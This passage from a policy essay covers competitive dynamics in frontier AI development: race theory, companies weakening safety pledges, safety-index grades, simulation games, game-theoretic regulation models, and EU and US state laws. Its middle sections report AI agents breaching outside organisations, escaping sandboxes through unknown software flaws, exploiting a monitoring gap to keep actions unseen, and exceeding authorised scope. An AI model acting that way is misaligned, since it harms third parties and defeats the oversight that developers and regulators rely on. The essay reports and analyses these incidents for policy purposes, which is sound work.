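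Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs are dangers in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that a state might attack even without MAIM, but a policy of preparing such attacks and regarding them as self-defence could still make them more common. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as the stakes grow clearer, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

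Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States and China are only months apart, so it isn't obvious that either could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, much as Aschenbrenner would, that automated research could widen the gap. If they are wrong, MAIM is less necessary, and threatening to bomb data centres would be a dangerous way to guard against an advantage that neither country was going to gain.

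MAIM also requires each side to leave its data centres open to attack, because Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection as a possible sign of a bid for dominance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend nearly the reverse: making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks, so that nobody gains by attacking it. This is a new form of Jervis's problem of telling attack from defence, because a bunker that protects a data centre from sabotage also protects a project that might be used to dominate everyone else. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers resilience combined with mutual restraint and assurances.

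### What democracies do with power

The best evidence that the character of states affects war is that established democracies have rarely, if ever, fought wars against each other. Jack Levy wrote in 1988 that this was as close to a law as the study of international relations had come. Kosuke Imai and James Lo found in 2021 that, to explain the pattern away, a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs. By their measure, the association is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer. This robustness doesn't measure how many wars democracy has prevented.

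Scholars seriously dispute what produces the peace between democracies. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa found in 1995 that democracies were not clearly less likely to fight each other before 1914, and that the effect was strongest after 1945, when most democracies were allied against the Soviet Union. Erik Gartzke attributed the peace to open markets and shared interests. Sebastian Rosato noted that the United States had helped to overthrow elected governments during the Cold War, which is hard to explain if democracies trust and respect one another. These objections cast more doubt on the claim that democracy causes the peace than on the observation that democracies rarely fight each other.

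The finding, though, is only about pairs of democracies. It suggests that a democratic China would be a safer rival to the United States, but not that an American lead in AI is safer than a Chinese one. Whichever country leads, the pair consists of one democracy and one autocracy, so the finding predicts the same risk of war. Democracies have fought many wars against other kinds of state, and most studies find them not much more peaceful overall.

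Democracies have also carried out preventive attacks. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, an American-led coalition invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons it did not have, and Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. All the targets were autocracies without nuclear weapons. Democratic institutions did not prevent these attacks, but nuclear weapons seem to have made governments of every kind more careful.

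The record of nuclear use supports the same conclusion. The United States, Basu's example, is the only country that has used atomic bombs in war, and it was a democracy that did so in 1945, while it alone had them. Nobody has used one in war since 1949, when retaliation became possible, even though both democracies and some very brutal dictatorships, including Stalin's and Mao's, have had them.

The atomic bombing of Japan is a single case, and it came at the end of a world war that the United States entered after Japan attacked it. The United States then kept its nuclear monopoly for four more years without using the bomb in war again, and nobody can say whether Stalin would have been as restrained with the same monopoly. The record gives good reason to doubt that a democracy will leave unmatched power unused, but it can't show that the type of government makes no difference.

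### Rivals that restraint cannot reassure

Everything so far assumes that rivals arm mainly because they are afraid. Charles Glaser, who has developed Jervis's theory further, separates states that want security from those he calls greedy, which want to expand even when they are safe. Restraint can calm a frightened state but not a greedy one, which may take it for weakness and ask for more. Jervis had described the resulting difficulty in 1976. Threats work against an expansionist state but provoke a frightened one, while concessions calm a frightened state but encourage an expansionist one, so a government needs to know which kind of rival it faces before it can choose well.

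Greed is part of a state's character, and better rules cannot remove it, although inspections and strong defences can make it less rewarding. Glaser's point also applies to the leader. China will accept an American lead without resorting to force only if it believes that the United States wants only security and will still do so once it has the power to take more.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable, and find two obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that consequences that would deter a country from breaking a promise today may look trivial once it has gained overwhelming power. The second, the type shift problem, is that a country's aims can change, because voters replace its leaders or because power changes the people who hold it. Even a sincere American president could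 not vouch for a successor ten years later. So even if the identity claim is right that the United States deserves trust, its rivals can't be sure of that for as long as they would need.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where China is uncertain. A Chinese leader might doubt that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy China's independence. If he gave each of these a 50% chance, independent of the others, he would put the chance that all three are true at 12.5%. Halving only the last probability would lower that to about 6%, which might be enough to prevent an attack. Patell and Guest's suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern how AI models behave, and changing how American institutions may use such systems.

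### The story of a race with China

Whether China acts out of fear or greed is partly a question of evidence, but many people in the American debate have answered it without examining the evidence closely. Talk of a race goes back at least to 2017, when Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation in AI would rule the world and China set itself the goal of leading the field by 2030. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, warned that the story of an AI arms race misread the danger and created new ones. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first.

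Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, distinguishes the general competition from the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence and use it for lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this claim is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which can use the claim to argue against regulation or for limits on their competitors. Rendall and colleagues compare them to earlier groups that knew more than the public about a foreign threat and profited from exaggerating it. Some people who make the claim surely believe it.

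The evidence about China's aims is mixed. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy or tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find little public evidence that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. This is only moderate evidence about Beijing's aims, because secret programmes leave few public signs. Patell and Guest note that some people in other countries want to build AI that outperforms humans at most mental work. China's armed forces are certainly interested in AI. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a rapid push to make AI part of military modernisation. It points to a study of thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024.

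China's army, like America's, is buying AI for drones, planning and surveillance to gain military strength, but that doesn't show that the Chinese government is gambling on superintelligence. The US government hasn't consistently acted as though it were in a race for superintelligence either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell China some powerful chips. Most likely, China wants AI for economic and military strength and has not yet committed to such a race, although that could change quickly and outsiders might not notice at once.

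The belief that China is racing could help to cause a race. If American officials hold it, they will spend more, impose more restrictions and talk about dominance. Chinese officials will then have better reason to think that the United States wants to use AI against them. They may respond with larger programmes and more secrecy, which Americans will take as proof that China was racing all along. If the two countries are in a stag hunt, this can end in a race even if neither is greedy.

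American companies can contribute to this without meaning to. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts repeatedly treated a private company's success with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. If they still think this way, a chief executive who promises an overwhelming lead will sound to Beijing as if he speaks for the American government, even when it disagrees with him.

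Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing research on how to keep AI under control, because no state gains from a rival losing control of it. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing the research would be sensible with a frightened rival, and even with a greedy one it would lower the risk of losing control. But if China did turn out to be greedy, helping it control its AI would also make it better able to use that AI for conquest.

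## What developers did under competition

It is hard to tell what governments want from AI, but the leading companies' record of promises and actions under close competition allows a rough test of the two claims. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they wanted to put more weight on safety, while Meta is mainly an advertising business. Such different companies should behave differently under the same pressure if who leads matters most, and much alike if rules and incentives matter most.

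### A promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety commitments, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The commitment didn't depend on what competitors did.

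Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic reasoned that the overall risk depends on every developer, so a careful company that paused alone might leave the world less safe. In its view, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, but only for a model powerful enough to fit two years of AI progress into one year. If no competitor is close to having such a model, Anthropic will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If competitors have such models or soon will, and all of them can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. But if Anthropic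 has no clear lead and even one of those competitors cannot make the argument, it promises no delay. Anthropic kept the appendix that contains these promises when it revised the policy in July.

A company in a stag hunt might well make promises like these, since it is willing to slow down if everyone else does. The promises are weak because one careless competitor releases Anthropic from them. Anthropic also doesn't say how many months would make a lead significant, the same gap Qian found in Washington.

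Anthropic changed its policy before competition had forced it to choose. It wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, expectations about rivals were enough to change a company's plans.

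Besides competition, Anthropic's announcement (2026) cited an anti-regulatory political climate and the company's uncertainty about whether its models had crossed some of the thresholds. One company might also be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable states' top-priority cyber operations "currently not possible". A company with no rivals would have faced some of these problems too, but would have had more time to solve them. For example, it could have waited for the results of a long laboratory trial like the one Anthropic supported to learn how much its models help with dangerous biology. Anthropic found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

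Any company that wanted to drop a promise might blame its competitors, so Anthropic's explanation is weak evidence by itself. Its rivals' similar behaviour is stronger evidence. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some now make their pledges conditional on what competitors do. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also gave up earlier bans on military uses of their models. Companies with different missions made similar changes on both issues, which favours the claim that the greatest risk lies in how competition is structured.

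Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel that graded the companies, says they now plan to release new systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. His claim goes further than Anthropic's policy, which requires the company to publish regular reports on its models' risks and explain whether the benefits justify them. However, publishing these reports does not commit the company to stop.

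All four companies are subject to American law and politics. They may have retreated because they feared one another, or because the US government had lost interest in safety and wanted speed. Both explanations are structural under the trading-places test when we compare American companies, but they call for different remedies.

Companies have also copied each other's caution. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards its policy required against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and it says the cost was reasonable. This gives some support to the identity claim, because one company's choice seems to have made others more careful. But Anthropic kept its commitment while that was manageable and withdrew it when the company expected the next safeguards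 to be much harder to provide alone.

### Agents that acted without permission

Developers with different missions also had similar failures in 2026. OpenAI reviewed its models' activity more widely after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

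These incidents don't show that competition was the cause. The companies train their agents in similar ways and hire from each other, so a company without rivals might have had the same trouble. Blaming competition would require evidence that someone skipped a check to save time. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. Security had clearly not kept up with the agents, but rushing is only one possible reason.

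The number of incidents is also a poor way to rank the companies. OpenAI's figure comes from a broad review, and a company that searches less will find less to report.

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, before resigning from Anthropic in September. In an opinion article, Sharma and Monalisa report his view that neither company was acting responsibly and that the industry was "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. As they summarise his reasoning, a company can see the danger of moving too fast and still conclude that it can't slow down because a competitor won't. Some researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what he said.

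Coxon could compare the companies in a way outsiders can't, and he found the same fault in both. But he is one witness, and employees who resign in protest are likely to be more alarmed than those who stay. If the most worried employees keep leaving, competition will also change who makes decisions inside these companies, and so partly shape the companies' character.

### Companies that stopped

Some developers paused or delayed work despite competition. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. The pause affected training meant to prepare its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI added that it had delayed its largest planned run of such training until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external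 tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

OpenAI's second pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped and reached the internet by using previously unknown flaws they had found in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

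OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its ability to monitor agents and shut them down. It decided for itself that it had done enough, and resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. METR and Redwood published their findings three weeks later without having verified OpenAI's claim that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards.

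OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Earlier in the year, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. These pauses show they were too pessimistic, at least about short periods. Companies have some freedom to be careful even in a close race, so who runs them matters.

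Developers may be free to pause only briefly. OpenAI risked little by stopping for eleven days. That is about 6% of a six-month lead over China, and the leading American companies are usually a few months apart. No company is known to have paused long enough to lose its place.

Most of the pauses also came soon after something had gone wrong. A company whose agents have just attacked someone else's systems has to worry about its customers, insurers and the law, so it may stop out of self-interest, whatever its mission. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more than a short pause would have, because it had already built the model. But customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a purely commercial company might have made the same decision.

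Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks from November is better evidence for the identity claim. The delay was longer than either of OpenAI's and came with a public argument for slowing down. However, Anthropic had the highest-scoring model at the time, and the race models predict that a leader can be more cautious. We would learn more about its values if it delayed for as long when it was behind.

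### How far safety practices differ

The Future of Life Institute's index allows a wider comparison of developers than the pauses do. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed. The table shows the overall scores, where a C is worth 2 and an A+ 4.3, and the grades for two areas. "Existential safety" is the area closest to loss of control.

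| Company | Country | Overall score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 (C+) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 (C) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 (C) | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 (D+) | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 (D-) | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D-) | C- | F |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | United States | 0.65 (F) | F | F |
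| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of about one grade. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice as large, although both are American. Shared federal law can't explain a gap of that size, so much of it must come from the companies themselves or their positions in the race. This is good support for the identity claim about which company leads, but weaker support for the claim about which country leads, because xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies, and those two also did better than Meta on current harms.

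The companies differ much less on existential safety. None got more than a D+, and six of the nine failed. Given these grades, probably none of them could make the strong argument about catastrophic risk that Anthropic asks of its competitors in its policy. A careful company might be noticeably better at preventing misuse today but only slightly better prepared to control a far more capable system.

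The scores also depend on how much companies disclose, because the panel relied on public documents and a voluntary survey. The four companies with the lowest scores, Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek, did not respond to the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. In *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, published with the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute attributed the gap between the best companies and the rest partly to limited disclosure. Some of the low scorers may therefore be safer than they look. But failure to respond can't fully explain the low scores, since Z.ai was not one of the four and still scored well below Meta.

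The comparison between countries has further problems. All three Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download and modify, as does Mistral, which told AFP that the institute's framework didn't suit its approach. The companies with the highest safety scores also have some of the most capable models, so a low score may partly reflect that companies that are behind have had less time to work on safety. The institute also thinks the Chinese companies' ratings are due more to Chinese regulation than to their own efforts, which would mean the scores partly reflect how competition is structured. But regulation doesn't guarantee a good score, since Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which regulates AI safety more than most places.

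Four of the eight companies that the institute graded in both December and July got a lower grade the second time, and only Meta got a higher one. Two of the four are American (OpenAI and xAI) and two are Chinese (Z.ai and DeepSeek). That looks like the result of a common pressure, although stricter grading could also explain it.

### Forty-three simulated races

A game can help show how much depends on a company's position, because players can take on any role, while real companies can't trade places. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe what they saw in 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they helped design and ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

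A session usually had 8 to 12 players, although some at conferences had up to 60. They formed four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represented two years. Every team chose two policy actions and divided up its research effort, openly or in secret, before a facilitator worked out the results. The teams were trying to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deployed such a system, a dice roll usually decided whether it was safe.

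The players came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and other groups, and at least 39 of the 43 sessions included some experts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly use words rather than numbers to describe how often things happened.

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when all research was public | Almost always |
| Governments competed through companies they supported | In most games |
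| Governments competed directly | In a large minority of games |
| The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader | In quite a few games |
| Teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly | In few games, usually with at least one team breaking the agreement |
| A team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

The last result is striking because many players worried about AI safety in real life, and in almost every game the facilitator explicitly offered the team the choice to wait. The players' own values seem to have mattered less than their roles. People playing companies told governments how important safety was while neglecting it in their own research. Players generally made the companies less responsible than either government, and portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States.

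In almost every game, at least one team championed safety, which often helped but didn't guarantee a good ending. The games that went well nearly always involved coordination between competitors, and often a pause before anyone built the most advanced systems. Leaders still mattered in some ways, as trust and existing agreements usually suffered when an American election replaced a Democratic president with a Republican one. However, the players' own politics may have influenced how they portrayed the new president.

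The games are weak evidence of how often real races would occur. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, and they describe it as implicitly zero-sum. They also judged the results of players' actions, then wrote the paper from their own recollections, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Players faced no real danger and tried to act as they thought a president or chief executive would, so a team's decision to race may reflect what it believed about Microsoft rather than what Microsoft would do.

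A better test would give similar people the same roles under different rules and compare how often they raced. Fernández Domingos and Han ran a controlled experiment, but they varied the danger and not the reward for winning, so their results can't show how many of the players' unsafe choices came from competition.

Running the games made Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who live in Britain and the United States and are strongly committed to Western values, more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They thought that would be far better than a global catastrophe. In their games, the losing side often attacked because it feared for its survival, and a guarantee of autonomy could remove much of that fear. They don't claim to know how to stop a winner from breaking such a guarantee, but they think it would take very strong technical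 safeguards and mutual oversight of both countries' most sensitive projects.

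## Rules for companies that compete within one country

Unlike rival states, rival companies in one country have a government above them that can make them all slow down at once. A national law is part of the structure of their competition by the trading-places test, since it stays in place whichever company leads. But a law helps only if careless work harms the common interest and the law stops companies from gaining by it.

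### When careless work spreads

In evolutionary game theory, players copy whoever is doing well instead of reasoning their way to the best move. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used it to study developers who race in pairs. Each developer takes a careful, slow course or a careless, fast one, and the more successful course spreads. The outcome depends on seven quantities:

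- W, the number of steps to the goal
- B, the prize for finishing first, which developers share if they tie
- b, the income the two developers share at each step
- c, the cost of precautions at each step
- s, the speed of a careless developer, when a careful one moves at 1
- p, the chance that a developer who is always careless has a disaster and loses everything
- q, the chance that inspectors catch a careless developer at a given step, which costs it that step's income

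In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. In the main example the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 steps, so the prize is worth 100 a step, compared with an income of 4. Two careful developers tie and share the prize. Two careless ones also tie, but they finish s times as fast, so each earns s times as much per step if it avoids a disaster. Both are better off being careful if 1 > s(1 − p), or

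p > 1 − 1/s.

That doesn't mean careful work will spread, because a careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful one. Count a careful developer's half of the prize as 1. It earns 1 against another careful developer and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer can expect 2s(1 − p) against a careful rival and s(1 − p) against a careless one. If developers meet both kinds equally often, careful work does better only if 1 > 3s(1 − p), or

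p > 1 − 1/(3s).

| Speed of careless work | Careless work pays for both | Careless work spreads although both lose by it | Careful work spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Risk below 33% | 33% to 78% | Above 78% |
| 2 | Below 50% | 50% to 83% | Above 83% |
| 3 | Below 67% | 67% to 89% | Above 89% |

Han and colleagues conclude that a short race needs regulation only when the level of risk is in a middle range. When the risk is higher, developers are careful anyway, and when it is lower, regulation slows work that was worth the risk.

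Rules can also do harm in a long race, where income from products matters more than a distant prize. Suppose precautions cost 1 a step, careless work is 1.5 times as fast, and inspectors catch careless developers half the time. Two careful developers earn 1 a step each, and two careless ones earn 1.5 each if they avoid a disaster, so both earn more on average by being careless when the risk is below 33%. Yet careful work spreads at any level of risk, because when inspectors catch a careless developer, its income goes to its careful rival.

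These results probably exaggerate the harm that regulation would do at the frontier, because they count only the developers' earnings. If each disaster also did the public harm equal to ten times a careful developer's earnings, careless work at 1.5 times the speed would be worthwhile only if the risk of disaster were below about 4%, instead of 33%. The formulas also assume that developers earn more by finishing sooner, which suits companies that go on to another race. If the prize comes only once and an early finish has no extra value, two careful developers always do better than two careless ones, but careless work still spreads whenever the risk is below 67%.

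Copying a rival's last move doesn't help in a short race. The careless developer gets ahead at the first step, and once the other copies it, both move at the same speed, so the gap never closes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, matching a rival's speed could keep both companies at a safe pace, but those companies earned profits throughout and there was no single prize for finishing first.

### Slowing the careless or helping the careful

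A fine on current income also does little in a short race, so *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines penalties and rewards that change a developer's speed. A careful developer can slow a careless rival by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, though this also slows the careful developer somewhat. If the penalty brings the rival to a halt, careful work can spread throughout the middle range of risk, even if the careful developer has to stop too. When the risk is low, though, a penalty that slows the rival a lot and the careful developer only a little can suppress fast work that would have benefited both.

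Rewards avoid that problem. Developers who give up 1.5 units of speed to make a careful rival 3 units faster do better than careless ones at any risk above 44%, rather than only above 78%. But careful developers who accept help without giving any do even better than the helpers, and once they have replaced the helpers, careless work can return. Han and colleagues prefer rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and strong penalties when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

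Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found that careless work spreads less when a few developers have many competitors and most have only a few. In such a market, a regulator could change every company's conduct by influencing only the few with many competitors. But about ten companies are at or near the frontier and most compete directly with one another, which is closer to the case where the benefit of uneven competition disappears.

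### The rules in December 2026

The European Union can enforce its AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The United States has no equivalent federal law. Tam's *United States* describes bipartisan bills that would require audits, incident reports and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had passed by late November. Three states have passed their own laws. California's took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in its final form in March, and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates SB 315 to 6 July.

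On 29 September, six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments.

| Rule | Status | Outside checks | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Outside experts must test very capable models | Company must report them to the EU's AI Office |
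| California | In force | No annual audit | Report within 15 days |
| New York | From 1 January 2027 | Company must describe how it uses outside assessors | Report within 72 hours |
| Illinois | From 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | Report within 72 hours |
| White House accord | Voluntary | External auditor due by 31 December 2026 | Not among its four commitments |

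The state laws apply mainly to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

### Penalties and liability

A fine deters a company if the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. The American penalties are too small to do this for most decisions about frontier AI. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is less than 0.6% of that revenue. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the original bill allowed penalties of $10 million and $30 million. Illinois has the same limits as New York's final law, according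 to a brief by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The European Commission can demand access to models and order companies to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Such a restriction is closer to the penalties that work in Han's models, because it can hold a company back while its rivals carry on.

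So far the Commission has only asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. On 6 November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' escapes from test environments.

A fine for those incidents might be overturned if challenged, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists doubt the Act applies, while a Commission official thinks it can if an escaped model affects the EU market. The enforcement team is also small, with 38 people when it started work, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. A study cited in Lawfare's *How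 Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 by 2030.

Liability lets victims, rather than regulators, make claims against a company. It makes developers take into account harm to other people, which competing companies otherwise have reason to ignore. Neither New York's law nor Illinois's gives victims a new right to sue, though New York's leaves existing liability in place. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill from February, would instead have exempted developers from liability for critical harms if they had published a safety protocol and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly.

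Liability is a poor deterrent to the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $500 billion did $5 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the cost. A court could also do little after a permanent loss of control over AI. Liability is better suited to harms a company could survive and pay for.

### Independent audits

An audit makes it harder for a company to break its promises unnoticed. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls Illinois's law the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The company pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the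 other. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. No company has to be audited before 2028.

The main weakness is that each company writes the safety framework it is audited against. The auditor checks whether the company follows that framework and meets the law's other publication rules. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An audit can therefore reveal that a company has broken its promises, but it can't stop a company from openly promising less because its competitors do. Had these rules been in force in February 2026, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause.

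The White House accord contains similar commitments but no legal penalty. It calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Officials and the companies set dates on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, when they also aim to have held the first board reviews. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House has considered giving the accord legal force.

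Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the accord's auditors. Her company sells AI audits and might gain from stricter standards, but the question is fair, since a company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Two California bills from 2025 addressed this problem. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Under early versions of SB 813, the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have a defence against some injury lawsuits. That defence would reward careful companies, as Han and colleagues recommend when a risk is uncertain, but it would also encourage companies to seek the most lenient certifier.

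### Evaluators inside the companies

An annual auditor may find out about a dangerous model months after the company began using it. Evaluators who work inside the company could see it much sooner, which would reduce the advantage of speeding up in secret. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in his September essay, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. Either company could withdraw its pledge.

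Embedded evaluators could have checked OpenAI's repairs before it ended its autumn pause in training. To be of much use, they would need the right to see unreleased models, warn people outside the company, and stay after an unwelcome finding. If they can report only to the company, its rivals still won't know whether it has kept to a slower pace.

### Duties to disclose

New York will require large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This covers models that haven't gone on sale, which a law about products might miss. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts this with California's 15-day deadline.

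New York's definition of a critical incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under these rules, since no one is known to have been hurt. A law meant to give early warning should probably also cover attacks that cause no harm.

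These reports go to the state and are exempt from its public records law. The state will publish only combined, anonymous information, beginning in 2028. Confidentiality protects security and trade secrets, and may make companies more candid, but it also prevents competitors from using the reports to check on one another.

In the EU, a duty to report incidents hasn't ensured that regulators hear about all of them from the companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had filed reports but that Brussels had learnt of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the November questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected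 the EU, and what the companies had changed. Disclosure rules also depend on good monitoring inside companies, because they can't report incidents they haven't detected.

### Agreeing to go slower

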